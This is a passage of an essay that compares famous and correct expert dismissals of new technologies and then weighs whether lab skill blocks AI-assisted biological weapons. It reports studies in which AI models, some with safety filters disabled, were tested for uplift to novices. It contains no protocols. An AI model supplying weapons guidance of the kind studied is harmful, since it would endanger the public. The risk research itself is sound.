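Bush gave fuller reasons in his 1949 book *Modern Arms and Free Men*. He thought the V-2 had nearly reached the useful limit for a single-stage chemical rocket. To go farther, engineers would have to shrink the payload, enlarge the rocket or add more stages, and the cost would be "astronomical". He also thought that "as long as atomic bombs are scarce", nobody would trust one to a complicated missile that might miss. Gainor points out that Bush didn't mention better fuels.

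The first intercontinental missiles, the Soviet R-7 and the American Atlas, flew in 1957, and the United States put Atlas into service two years later. That was twelve years after Vannevar Bush's 1945 testimony, so his prediction that such missiles were "many years" away was defensible. But he was plainly wrong to doubt that missiles would ever fly more than 1,000 miles and to claim that long-range missiles would never be worth their cost.

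Gainor thinks the hydrogen bomb changed the calculation more than anything else. The United States first tested one in 1952, and scientists soon predicted that later versions would be much lighter than the early atomic bombs and hundreds of times as powerful. A lighter bomb could travel on a smaller rocket. A more powerful one could miss by more and still destroy its target, because the distance R at which a blast does a given amount of damage grows with the cube root of the bomb's yield Y:

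$$R \propto Y^{1/3}$$

A bomb 500 times as powerful does the same damage about eight times as far away, over an area about 60 times as large. The cost per target therefore fell steeply, even if the rocket became no cheaper or more accurate. In 1952, government scientists found that a blunt shape would help a warhead survive the heat of re-entry. The air force gave the Atlas missile a high priority in 1954.

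Some historians have accused the air force of holding back the missile because it preferred bombers. Gainor disagrees and argues that the doubts were largely reasonable until the hydrogen bomb arrived. He notes that the Soviet Union also waited until 1954 to approve its missile. The missile's supporters had made technical mistakes too. Von Kármán's group expected long-range missiles to need wings, and the air force spent heavily on two winged designs. It cancelled one in 1958 and kept the other in service for only about two years.

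Bush had said openly that his conclusion held only "as long as" atomic bombs stayed scarce, so readers in 1949 who expected them to become plentiful had reason to doubt it, even though they couldn't have predicted a lightweight hydrogen bomb. They could also have found experts who disagreed with him, since several scientists, including Szilard, had spoken favourably of atomic missiles at the same Senate hearings. Lawrence Hafstad, a leading missile researcher, took a middle view that has held up well. He warned in 1946 that guided missiles would take a long time because they needed so many technical advances.

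Bush also opposed such missiles because, according to Gainor, he worried that Americans would see "push-button war" as an easy way to avoid the difficulty and expense of fighting. That may have been a good reason not to want the missiles, but it had no bearing on whether engineers could build them.

### Launch executives on reusable boosters

In the early 2010s, launch companies let a rocket's booster, the first stage that lifts it off the ground, fall into the sea after one flight. Elon Musk's SpaceX planned to land the boosters of its Falcon 9 rocket and fly them again. At a conference in Singapore in 2013, Richard Bowles of Arianespace, the company that sells launches on Europe's Ariane rockets, dismissed the idea as a "dream", as Zavia and Mora recount in *12 Years After Mocking SpaceX's Reusable Rocket 'Dream'*.

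Other executives were more careful. The Space Review's *Reusability and other issues facing the launch industry* (2014) reports on a panel in Washington that March. Phil Slack, whose company sold launches on Russia's Proton rocket, said nobody would say no to reuse, but he doubted that any of SpaceX's rivals would look at it within ten years. Stéphane Israël, the head of Arianespace, said his company was looking at reuse but that it wasn't a major priority.

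Slack and other executives expected demand to stay flat, at 20 to 25 large communications satellites a year. On that assumption, they had a fair case against reuse. A company that made ten launches a year and used each booster ten times would need to build only one booster a year, but would still have to pay for the factory and its skilled workers. Barry Matsumori of SpaceX was the only panellist who expected lower prices to create more demand.

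Reuse also looked expensive because engineers had needed months to prepare the Space Shuttle for each new flight. Gwynne Shotwell, SpaceX's president, agreed that reusing a rocket that wasn't designed for it would be "inviting disaster". In Advanced Television's *SpaceX 'discount' welcomed by market*, she says the key is to design a rocket that, like an airliner, doesn't need refurbishing after every flight. Anyone who estimated costs from the Shuttle would therefore have assumed a design that SpaceX was trying to avoid.

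SpaceX landed a booster after an orbital launch in December 2015 and flew a used one in March 2017. By late 2025 one booster had flown 30 times. The company launched more than 130 Falcon rockets in 2024, most of them carrying its own Starlink internet satellites. The executives had been counting satellites other companies would order, and didn't foresee that a launch company might become its own largest customer.

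In June 2016 Jean-Yves Le Gall, head of the French space agency and a former head of Arianespace, said that many in Europe, including senior people in the industry, had thought Musk "just hot air" only months before (Advanced Television, *Musk "wake up call" to Europe's space industry*, 2016). Europe still chose a single-use rocket, Ariane 6, which first launched in 2024. ArianeGroup, which builds it, has since begun developing a smaller reusable rocket.

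Arianespace's business depended on expendable rockets, so it had an obvious interest in keeping them. In *One-on-one with the chief executive of Arianespace* (2014), Stephen Clark asked Israël about SpaceX. Israël cited his company's 58 successful launches in a row and its plans for two more Ariane rockets, but didn't mention reuse. Governments also had an interest in keeping Ariane, because they wanted to be independent of foreign launchers. In Satellite Observation's *CNES director of launchers talks reusable rockets* (2018), a French official recalls that the United States agreed to launch an early European communications satellite only if Europe didn't use it commercially. Independence was a good reason to keep building Ariane, but it wasn't evidence about whether reuse would pay.

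SpaceX had just as much reason to sound optimistic, which makes Shotwell's caution more believable. In March 2014 she called reuse "a really hard problem" and gave the next recovery test a slightly less than 50% chance of success.

Some outsiders saw the risk in Europe's choice. In September 2013 SpaceX relit a booster's engine and slowed its fall, although the booster then began to spin and lost its fuel supply before it reached the sea. Three months later a blogger, Robert Clark (2013), argued that Europe's plan for a solid-fuelled Ariane 6 amounted to a bet that SpaceX would fail. If SpaceX succeeded, he wrote, Europe would have wasted billions and have to start again with liquid fuel. Even a one-in-three chance that reuse would work would have made this a bad bet.

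### Four errors and how to spot them

The table gives the main error in each case and a question that could have revealed it.

| Who doubted | Main error | A question to ask at the time | Time until events proved the doubt wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rutherford, 1933 | He took present practice for a physical limit | What if one reaction could set off the next? | 9 years |
| Leahy, 1945 | The deciding fact lay in another field | Which step will fail, and what do guns and shells show about it? | A few months |
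| Bush, 1945 and 1949 | His cost estimate assumed the old design, with heavy and scarce atomic bombs | What if the bombs became lighter, cheaper or more powerful? | 8 to 12 years |
| Launch executives, 2013–14 | They had an interest in the old way, and assumed the old demand | Who would buy launches if the price fell? | 2 to 4 years |

Leahy's error is the easiest for a layperson to catch, because catching it takes only a rough idea of what the expert's field covers. Bush's error is harder to catch, because the layperson has to guess which of the expert's assumptions will fail. It helps to ask the expert which assumption matters most to her estimate, and then ask AI researchers whether AI could make that assumption false. An expert's stake in the old way of doing things is easy to discover, but it is weak evidence that her doubts are mistaken.

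Finding one of these errors in an expert's objection doesn't tell a reader when the technology will arrive or what form it will take. Szilard looked for a nuclear chain reaction in the wrong elements, and von Kármán expected long-range missiles to have wings. In March 2014 Shotwell hoped that SpaceX would bring a booster back to the launch site that year and fly one again in 2015, but each took one to two years longer. Forecasts can also put a technology too late. Wells imagined atomic bombs three decades before anyone built one, but he set the war in which they destroyed cities in 1956, eleven years after Hiroshima.

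## Past cases where insiders were right, and what separates the two groups

Rutherford, Leahy and Bush are famous as doubters partly because they turned out to be wrong. Insiders have also doubted plans that later failed or ran years late. Physicists questioned beam weapons against missiles, car-industry analysts questioned Tesla's automated factory, and radiologists questioned a forecast that AI would soon make them unnecessary. People who doubted the promised dates for driverless cars were also right, though those who thought the cars would never work were wrong.

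### The physicists' report on beam weapons

In March 1983 President Reagan asked American scientists for a system that could destroy ballistic missiles before they reached the United States. Supporters of his Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) expected a great deal from *directed-energy weapons* (lasers and beams of fast particles). Scientists disagreed about whether these weapons could work, so the American Physical Society (APS), a professional body for physicists, set up a panel to study them. SDIO's *Perspectives On The American Physical Society Directed Energy Report* (1987), a collection from the Pentagon office that ran SDI, reprints the panel's summary with objections to it.

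The panel's members knew the subject as well as anyone. Its chairs were Nicolaas Bloembergen of Harvard, who had won a Nobel Prize for work with lasers, and Kumar Patel of Bell Laboratories, who had invented the carbon dioxide laser. Other members worked at the Air Force Weapons Laboratory and Sandia, a national weapons laboratory. The committee that reviewed the report included the laser pioneers Charles Townes and Arthur Schawlow.

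They compared what each machine had achieved with what it would have to do against missiles. They gave most of the gaps in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten.

| Technology | Best result by 1987 | Improvement needed |
|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen fluoride and deuterium fluoride lasers | More than 200 kilowatts | At least 2 orders of magnitude in power |
| Atomic iodine laser | 5 kilowatts | At least 5 orders of magnitude in power |
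| Excimer lasers, which fire ultraviolet pulses | About 10 kilojoules per pulse | At least 4 orders of magnitude in pulse energy |
| Electron beams | Guided over 95 metres | At least 3 orders of magnitude in average power, and a range of up to 1,000 kilometres or more |
| Mirrors that correct for turbulence in the air | Fewer than 100 adjustable elements | More than 10,000 elements |

The parts depended on one another, so engineers would have had to close the gaps together. The attacker could also respond with decoys or faster missiles, and the panel thought these might need fewer orders of magnitude of improvement than the defence did.

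The panel wrote that there was too little information to decide whether the weapons would work, and that it would take a decade or more of intensive research just to make an informed decision. It did not call them impossible. "We did not say whether it will work because we don't know," Patel told reporters, according to Physics Today (1987).

Supporters of SDI attacked the estimate of a decade. The Heritage Foundation's *Why the Physicists' SDI Study Is Flawed* argued that the panel had overlooked how fast the research was moving, and cited a particle accelerator that had performed much better than expected. Gregory Canavan, a physicist at Los Alamos, wrote a 70-page paper on the report and later argued with the panel's two chairs in print (Canavan, Bloembergen and Patel (1987), in *Debate on APS Directed‐Energy Weapons Study*). The SDI office complained that nothing in the body of the report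 justified a specific timeline.

That last complaint is a fair one, because a gap doesn't become a date until someone adds a rate of progress. If a quantity improves by a fraction g each year, the number of years t it takes to close a gap is

$$t = \frac{\ln(\text{gap})}{\ln(1+g)}$$

A hundredfold gap takes about 13 years to close at 41% improvement a year (a doubling every two years), but 94 years at 5%. The panel's measurements of the gaps were therefore much stronger evidence than its estimate of how long they would take to close. Even the SDI office accepted the measurements as a benchmark for its own progress, although critics disputed some technical points.

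The APS's governing council went beyond the physics when it declared that SDI should not be a controlling factor in American security planning or arms control. According to the SDI office, the council didn't consult several of the panel's members before doing so. Expertise in lasers doesn't make someone an authority on arms control, so a reader in 1987 should have given the council's statement less weight than the panel's table of gaps.

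The doubts have held for almost forty years. No country has deployed a beam weapon that can protect it from a long-range missile attack. The closest attempt was an American iodine laser of roughly a megawatt, about 200 times as powerful as such lasers were in 1987. Mounted on a converted Boeing 747, it shot down a test missile in February 2010. Robert Gates, the defence secretary, had already told Congress that the laser would need to be 20 to 30 times as powerful to fire from a useful distance, and the Pentagon later ended the programme.

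### Car-industry analysts on Tesla's factory

In May 2016 Elon Musk promised that Tesla would make 500,000 cars a year by 2018, two years earlier than it had planned. One industry forecaster called this "beyond challenging" in the Associated Press article *Tesla's brash new plan to build half a million cars in 2018*. Most of the growth was to come from the Model 3, a cheaper car not yet in production. Musk wanted to build it in a factory he nicknamed the "alien dreadnought", with nobody on the production line, because people would slow the machines to "people speed".

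MIT Technology Review's *Tesla's Next Broken Promise* compared the promise with the output of typical car factories. A typical assembly line makes about 60 cars an hour, or roughly 1,000 a day on two shifts. That would be 250,000 a year without interruptions, but shortages, breakdowns and design changes usually reduce it to between 100,000 and 150,000. Tesla had delivered just over 140,000 cars in total. The article concluded that Musk would miss his deadline, though it acknowledged that he might pull off a surprise.

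Tesla began producing the Model 3 in July 2017, when it expected to reach 20,000 cars a month by December. It made 260 in the three months to September, about three a day (Jamaica Gleaner, 2017).

Max Warburton, a financial analyst who had earlier studied car plants around the world for an MIT research group, wrote in a March 2018 report that "automation in final assembly doesn't work" and that Volkswagen and General Motors had already tried it and failed, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Tips Tesla Cap to Humans After Robots Undercut Model 3*. The best Japanese manufacturers limited automation and added it only once a process was running steadily. He warned that a company that automates a process before then also automates its errors.

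General Motors had learned this at great expense in the 1980s. Ars Technica's *Experts say Tesla has repeated car industry mistakes from the 1980s* quotes a history of the company's plant at Hamtramck, Michigan, where painting robots sprayed one another and a single stopped welder halted the whole line. Even rare faults can stop a long line often. If a line has 100 machines in a row, with no spare stock between them, and each independently works 99.5% of the time, the line runs only about 61% of the time (0.995¹⁰⁰). People make a line less fragile because they can work around a fault or put in extra hours. Musk said in November 2017 that Tesla had been able to do this with its earlier models, which it had automated much less.

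Musk conceded the point on 13 April 2018, writing that "excessive automation at Tesla was a mistake" (Korosec, 2018, *Tesla CEO Elon Musk Admits 'Humans Are Underrated'*). Tesla had already removed a complicated network of conveyor belts that never worked properly.

Musk then put up another assembly line in a tent outside the factory. Warburton told Fortune (2018) that "words fail me" and called it insanity. Within days, Tesla reached its target of 5,000 Model 3s a week, partly with cars from the tent. It made about half a million cars in 2020, the year it had originally planned to do so before Musk brought the target forward. Warburton's criticism of the tent was much less accurate than his objection to the robots, for which he had named a mechanism and two companies that had failed because of it. As Fortune quoted him, he gave no reason for his criticism of the tent.

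Car plants still need people. Hansen (2026) reports in *Robots are everywhere in Hyundai’s Georgia plant, but they can’t do everything* that the factory does many steps with nobody in sight but keeps workers in crucial roles. In November 2026, Volvo's first humanoid robots were still learning to place parts in two fixtures, and the company plans a wider pilot for 2027 (Potter, in *Volvo Says Humanoid Robots Will Work Alongside Line Workers*). But Warburton's objection concerned robots that couldn't notice or correct their own mistakes. It would be much weaker if AI could run a line as flexibly as a good foreman, so we can't infer much from it about factories in a scenario that assumes such an AI.

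### Radiologists and Geoffrey Hinton

Geoffrey Hinton, who later shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told a conference in Toronto in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it obvious that AI would outperform them within five years, though he allowed it might take ten. Many radiologists replied that reading scans was only part of their work. They also decide which scans a patient needs, discuss results with other doctors and carry out procedures.

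Demand for radiologists has since grown. Steve Lohr reported in the New York Times in May 2025 that the Mayo Clinic employed more than 400 of them, 55% more than when Hinton spoke. Deena Mousa wrote in *Works in Progress* the same year that American hospitals had offered a record 1,208 training places in diagnostic radiology. Hinton told Lohr that he had spoken too broadly in 2016, had been thinking only of image analysis, and was wrong about the timing but not the direction.

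He was right that AI would become good at reading images. Gommers and colleagues reported the full results of a Swedish randomised trial of about 106,000 women in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (January 2026). In one group, two radiologists read each breast scan, as usual. In the other, radiologists had help from an AI that scored each scan for risk, and a second radiologist normally read only the scans with the highest scores. Screening caught 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it, and AI did not increase false alarms. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common with AI, but that difference could have been due to chance.

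Earlier results from the trial showed that AI cut the radiologists' reading work by 44%. If hospitals needed radiologists only to read a fixed number of mammograms, a cut that large would have put many of them out of work. That hasn't happened because hospitals order more scans than they used to and radiologists also do other work. Hinton's knowledge of neural networks didn't help him foresee these facts about medicine. He made the same mistake in promoting a technology that Leahy made in doubting one.

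The radiologists have been right for only about ten years. The trial tested AI together with radiologists, so it can't show how well a hospital would manage with AI alone. The employment figures are from hospitals using the AI of 2025 or earlier.

### Driverless cars

With driverless cars, the insiders were the optimists. Chris Urmson, who led Google's driverless-car project, said in a 2015 talk that his team was determined that his eleven-year-old son, who could get a driving licence in four and a half years, would never need one. In April 2019 Musk predicted more than a million driverless Tesla taxis by the end of 2020. Neither came close to happening, as sceptics had said at the time.

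In the interview *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* (Cotra and Lee), the journalist Timothy B. Lee explains part of the difficulty. He says that about ten years ago, the software of Google's self-driving project, now Waymo, handled 99% of situations correctly, and people tried to extrapolate when it would reach 99.99%. That meant eliminating 99 of every 100 remaining errors. Each round of fixes leaves rarer errors, so engineers have to drive farther to find the next one. Lee made a similar misjudgment about delivery robots that carry lunches along pavements. Six years ago he wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere, but they still aren't, although the company behind them has grown a great deal.

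But anyone who said that driverless taxis would never work was wrong. By September 2026, Waymo was carrying the public in 14 American cities (Compton 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). In October it opened the service to everyone in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa (Waymo 2026, *From the road*), and within two weeks it was adding nearly 250 square miles of coverage in five areas (Lambert 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). It has more than 1,200 cars in the San Francisco area and at least 3,600 in its ten largest markets combined, according to a Bloomberg breakdown reproduced in Herger (2026), *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat*.

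California's regulator publishes the most detailed figures. In September 2026 Waymo gave 1.53 million driverless rides in the state, about 357,000 a week and 50% more than a year earlier (Hubbard 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). Waymo's remote staff still stepped in about four times for every 100 rides over the summer. Almost half of the miles the cars drove had no passenger aboard. The division of Alphabet that includes Waymo lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the third quarter (Hong 2026, *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*).

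A reader in 2016 who trusted the sceptics should have moved most of the probability of driverless taxis from the 2010s into the 2020s and 2030s, but not to "never". The same applies to an AI scenario that has a date. If a production engineer says that robots can't run a factory by 2030, she may be giving a reason to expect the danger later, so the reader should also ask her about 2040.

### Why famous examples mislead

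People collect experts' wrong dismissals because they are funny and because a working machine now exists as proof of the mistake. A correct dismissal usually leaves no record, because the machine doesn't get built, investors stop talking about it, and nobody repeats what the engineer said at the meeting.

The effect on a reader's impression can be very large. The odds that a remembered dismissal was wrong are

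$$\frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{right}} \times \frac{\text{share of wrong ones remembered}}{\text{share of right ones remembered}}$$

where the first fraction is the true ratio. Suppose insiders dismiss 1,000 proposals and are right about 900 of them. If people remember half of the mistakes and 2% of the correct dismissals, they will remember 50 mistakes and 18 successes. Insiders who were right 90% of the time will seem to have been wrong 74% of the time. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones, but a collection of famous quotations would look much the same whether experts were usually right or usually wrong.

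The way experts word their doubts also distorts their track record. Someone who says "it will never work" can be proven wrong at any time, but there is no date on which the prediction is confirmed. "It won't work by 2018" can be checked once the deadline passes. The failures of confident doubters are therefore easy to see, while hardly anybody notices when more careful doubters are right.

### Studies that scored whole sets of forecasts

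A better method is to check every forecast in a set of publications. Kott and Perconti (2018) did this for ground warfare in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*. They took 81 statements about the technology of 2020 from five 1990s sources: a magazine article, a think-tank report, a book by the defence analyst Michael O'Hanlon, an army study and a novel by an army intelligence officer. A typical statement was that swarms of armed drones would be able to destroy many ground targets.

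Ten senior army scientists judged the forecasts, with four to ten judges per forecast. A forecast counted as true if a complete system anywhere in the world had passed its tests, was on sale, or was in use, even experimentally. The judges could give partial credit, and where they disagreed, Kott and Perconti gave extra weight to those who knew the field best. The average score was 0.76 out of 1.

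That is a surprisingly good result for forecasts made twenty years or more ahead, but the method was generous. Kott and Perconti left out statements too vague to judge. They also counted a technology as having arrived once a single tested system existed, which is far short of an army having thousands of them. They were strict in one respect, deleting caveats such as "if sufficient progress is made" and scoring what was left as a plain prediction.

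The 38 statements about sensing, communication, computing and electronic warfare scored 0.87 on average, while the 43 about weapons, armour and vehicles scored 0.65, a gap unlikely to arise by chance. Since most of the statements predicted that something would exist, a low score generally means forecasters expected too much. This adds to the forecasting tournament's limited evidence that physical technology takes longer than people expect.

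Kott and Perconti also summarise an older study with the same pattern. Albright (2002) checked 100 innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had listed in 1967 as likely by the year 2000. About 80% of the predictions about computers and communications were correct, compared with less than half in every other field. Albright suggested that forecasters did well on computers because costs were already falling steadily in 1967, which gave the forecasters a trend to extend.

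Fye and colleagues (2013) reached a much gloomier conclusion. They counted a forecast as successful only if the event happened close to the year it named, with a margin on either side of 30% of the forecast's length. A ten-year forecast made in 2000 would succeed if the event came between 2007 and 2013. By this test, 38–39% of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14% of longer ones did. They excluded forecasts of more than twenty years as outliers.

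Much of the difference between 14% and 76% probably comes from the scoring. If a technology arrived ten years earlier than predicted, the forecast would fail Fye's test but pass Kott and Perconti's, which set a deadline but no earliest date. Forecasters seem considerably better at predicting what people will eventually build than when, as they were with driverless cars.

None of these studies compares insiders with outsiders. Kott and Perconti chose not to rank their five sources, partly because it would be unfair to judge a novelist on accuracy and because they had removed O'Hanlon's discussions of uncertainty. Kahn and Wiener were generalists writing about dozens of fields, and Albright had no matching list from specialists.

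The studies also contain few dismissals. Kott and Perconti's list includes two from O'Hanlon, who said that neither laser weapons nor electromagnetic guns would be available on ground vehicles or aircraft, but nearly all the others are predictions that something will exist. Kott and Perconti acknowledge that they did not look for technologies that forecasters had failed to predict, which is where an insider's wrong dismissal would appear. One small study they describe did score negative predictions. In 1981, forecasters predicted that nine of 18 possible developments in mental health care would happen and the other nine would not. Thirty years later, 13 of the 18 predictions had proved correct. Someone tossing a coin would do at least that well about one time in twenty.

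### Comparing the cases

The table sorts the doubts described so far into four kinds of objection: a physical limit rules it out; no method is known; it would take too much time, money or skill; or someone would stop the attempt. It leaves out the Castle Bravo test, where physicists mispredicted the yield.

| Doubt | Kind of objection | Did the doubters quantify it? | Whose field held the deciding fact? | What happened, and was any error about possibility or timing? |
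|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicists on igniting the atmosphere, 1946 | Physical limit | Yes, with a safety factor | Their own | Held |
| Smalley on molecular assemblers, 2001–03 | Physical limit, then no known method | No | His own | Partly wrong about possibility, and the rest is undecided |
| Rutherford on atomic power, 1933 | No known method | Not in the reported speech | His own | Wrong about possibility |
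| Leahy on the atomic bomb, 1945 | None that he explained | No | Nuclear physicists' | Wrong about possibility |
| Bush on long-range missiles, 1945–49 | Too expensive, no known method | Loosely, as range and cost | Bomb designers', as much as rocket engineers' | Wrong about possibility, defensible about timing |
| Launch executives on reusable boosters, 2013–14 | Too expensive | Partly, from a fixed number of launches | Engineers' and customers' at a rival company | Wrong about timing, and about possibility for those who called it a dream |
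| APS panel on beam weapons, 1987 | No known method at the power needed | Yes, in orders of magnitude | Their own | Held, with possibility left open |
| Analysts on Tesla's factory, 2016–18 | Too slow, too unreliable | Yes for output, no for automation | Their own | Held for the 2018 deadline and for the robots of the time |
| Radiologists on Hinton's forecast, 2016 | Too many other skills needed | No | Their own | Held for about ten years so far |
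| Sceptics on driverless cars, 2010s | Too unreliable | Rarely | Software engineers' | Held on timing, wrong about possibility for those who said never |

The 1946 and 1987 doubts had the fullest calculations, and both held up. Both papers also stated what would have to change for the conclusion to fail: a far bigger bomb for the first, and a laser a hundred times as powerful for the second. Doubters were right more often when the deciding fact lay in their own field. Rutherford is the clear exception, and his case shows that even the leading authority on a subject can overlook a method that nobody has yet discovered.

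These patterns are plausible, but ten cases can't establish them. Excluding Smalley and the driverless-car sceptics, whose results were mixed, leaves eight. Doubters were right in four of the five cases where the deciding fact was in their own field, and in none of the three where it wasn't. If expertise made no difference, a split this lopsided would still occur about 7% of the time. The classification is also open to argument. The launch executives sold rockets, so a reader could reasonably say that the deciding fact was in their field too, and moving that one case raises the probability to 21%.

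Even those percentages are too favorable, because they assume random selection. All ten cases are here because they are well documented and make a point. A proper test would need a list of specialists' dismissals, recorded at the time with dates and reasons, including the hundreds about inventions nobody remembers.

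## Biology: does hands-on skill block an AI-assisted attack?

Biologists who doubt that AI could help an amateur make a biological weapon often say that the work takes practised manual skill and a trained eye. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley of George Mason University has developed this argument further than almost anyone. She and a colleague interviewed scientists, technicians and managers from the old American and Soviet weapons programmes. Her doctorate is in economics, so her expertise in weapons work is interactional, meaning that it comes from talking to practitioners rather than from doing the work herself.

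### What documents and money failed to buy

In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley describes a Soviet factory at Stepnogorsk, Kazakhstan, that needed five years to make a weapon designed by an institute in Russia, despite having extensive written protocols and samples. The factory's staff filled the gaps in their knowledge only when a team from the institute came to work beside them. They then spent three more years adapting the process to their own equipment, skills and surroundings, and the resulting weapon differed from the Russian original. Staff at another Soviet site also had full documents for a weapon but couldn't produce it until its designers came to help.

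She gives more cases in an older podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*. Leading virologists at a Soviet centre spent its first five years learning weapons work, even though experienced weapons scientists were training them. Veterans of the American weapons programme told her they needed about two decades to feel they knew enough. She thinks only these two countries ever succeeded, and only to a limited degree.

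Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thinks documents fall short because they can't hold all the knowledge a task requires. Some of it belongs to one person, who may not know she has it. Some belongs to a team and is lost when the team breaks up, because no member has all of it. Conditions in the building matter too. She recounts a case studied by Kathleen Vogel, another scholar of weapons programmes. A Belgian researcher spent about a year in a New York laboratory learning one textbook procedure. He could do it by the time he left, but not after he got home, and his colleagues suspected the water was the cause.

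Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult, tried to make biological weapons in the 1990s and failed despite its wealth. Second Thoughts' *Tacit Knowledge* estimates that wealth at $1 billion, while the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point puts it in the hundreds of millions. The cult also recruited scientists, doctors and engineers. Its best-known attack, which killed 13 people in the crowded Tokyo subway in 1995, used nerve gas, a chemical weapon.

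Secrecy made bioweapons work harder for Aum and for several governments. A secret programme separates its staff to limit what any one of them can reveal, but this also stops them from helping one another solve problems. Its leaders also tend to promote loyal people over competent ones. According to Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a dentist ran one of the facilities in South Africa's programme.

She argues that a chatbot's advice is more written instruction, of the kind the factory at Stepnogorsk already had. Beginners can't tell when the advice is wrong, and even correct advice has to be adapted to a particular laboratory. Growing a microbe is also only the start of making a weapon, and each later stage takes different skills. Vogel, a professor at Arizona State University, similarly writes in an article on AI and threat assessment that AI could become a concern for weapons development, but "that possibility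 remains distant". In *Possible Is Not Plausible*, the weapons policy specialists Arnold and Mauroni (2026) more bluntly describe current talk about unconventional weapons as fantastical.

### How far the history reaches

The workers at Stepnogorsk did eventually make the weapon. Their experience shows that written instructions leave years of work to do, so the objection is about time and skill, and a capable enough adviser might reduce the need for both. The Soviet and American programmes were also trying to meet military requirements, in quantities that armies could store and use. A small group might settle for much less, in which case the five years and the two decades would overstate how long it needed.

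Aum's failure is weaker evidence than it looks because it had several causes, and nobody can tell what would have happened if one of them had been absent. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley says that the people in the cult's biological programme had no expertise suited to the work they had chosen. An AI model with knowledge of the subject might have supplied some of that expertise, but it wouldn't have fixed the cult's secrecy or bad management.

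The interviewer also asked her whether she would worry about a machine that could look at a dish and tell whether the cells were healthy. She doubted that anyone could build one, because it would have to capture tacit knowledge. AI has since matched top virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which includes pictures of cells. Judging a real dish under a microscope is harder than answering a test question, but such a machine no longer seems far-fetched. Her knowledge of what happened at Stepnogorsk doesn't make her an authority on what software will be able to recognize.

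One of her interviews shows that an expert's view can depend on how the question is asked. Soon after the 2001 anthrax letters in the United States, she asked a former Soviet weapons scientist whether terrorists could make such a weapon. He said it would be easy. She then had him go through the whole process, and at each stage he thought of something else they would have to know. By the end he had changed his mind, and American veterans changed theirs too. This fits the Active Site trial, where virologists' forecasts greatly overestimated what beginners could do. But asking only what could go wrong brings out only the obstacles, so it would have been useful to ask him how many ways there were round each one.

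### The reply from SecureBio and RAND

Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak of SecureBio, who call the barrier a myth, object that people use "tacit knowledge" for skills that differ enormously in difficulty. Jia and colleagues arrange the skills by how long they take to learn:

- Basic handwork, such as measuring liquids and keeping things sterile, takes days with a teacher and weeks without one.
- Following a procedure in order and spotting common failures takes weeks to months.
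- Adjusting a procedure to a particular laboratory takes months to years.
- Working out why an experiment has failed in a way that nobody has documented takes years.

Jia and colleagues accept that the judgment at the hard end of this range is a real barrier for beginners. The three years of adjustment at Stepnogorsk fit their estimates reasonably well, so the two sides disagree less about learning times than the word "myth" suggests. The dispute is about whether an attacker needs the hard skills. Jia and colleagues say the simplest path to harm requires only the basic ones, while Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thinks every stage needs adjustment and judgment. Outsiders will find this hard to settle, because a detailed public argument on either side would help attackers.

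To show how common the basic skills are, SecureBio's scientists cite the 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences that American universities awarded in 2022, and the 7,500 students a year who enter iGEM, a contest in engineering living things. Nearly all these people learned beside someone who already had the skills, an advantage the first staff at Stepnogorsk lacked. The figures are therefore weak evidence about beginners working alone, but stronger evidence of a different danger, which is that a very large number of people have already got past the barrier.

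Brent and McKelvey made a stronger claim in a 2025 RAND paper, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*. They tested models from 2024 and concluded that they were "already capable of guiding motivated users" to develop biological weapons. They argue that safety assessments wrongly assume such work needs tacit knowledge at all. Their evidence covers the guidance models can write, but doesn't show that a beginner could follow it or get equally good guidance by asking his own questions. Researchers at Active Site put beginners in a laboratory to find out.

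### Inside the Active Site trial

Active Site's 153 beginners had at most two weeks' laboratory experience in the relevant techniques. Four in five were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields, so they were probably better prepared than most of the public. They had 39 four-hour sessions. Everyone, including the internet-only group, first had four hours' training in using AI. The AI group could use the leading mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters for this subject switched off. The scientists who judged the results didn't know which group each sample came from.

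Nobody in the trial made anything dangerous. The virus can't reproduce by itself, and biologists generally consider it simpler to make than influenza. The three core tasks were growing cells, joining DNA and producing the virus. The table gives the share of each group that succeeded, with figures from the published paper and Active Site's own summary.

| Task | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
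| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 78% | 82% |
| Growing human cells | 55% | 69% |
| Joining pieces of DNA | 18% | 16% |
| Producing the harmless virus | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The main result, in the bottom row, shows no sign that AI helped, but the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

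That is why they pooled the tasks and also looked at the steps within each one. The pooled estimate was a 1.4-fold gain, with an upper limit of about 2.6. They split the four harder tasks into 22 steps, and in 21 of those, a larger share of the AI group than of the group without AI completed the step. For each task, their model estimated a probability between 81% and 96% that AI helped people get further. People with AI also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. AI probably helped beginners somewhat, but it very probably didn't triple their chances on a typical task.

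The results across tasks don't fit well with the idea that hand skill is the main obstacle. Growing cells was expected to require a mentor most, because it depends on sterile technique and seeing whether cells are healthy. But more than half the people without AI managed it, which surprised the researchers. Far fewer could join pieces of DNA, a task that begins with choosing the right pieces at a computer.

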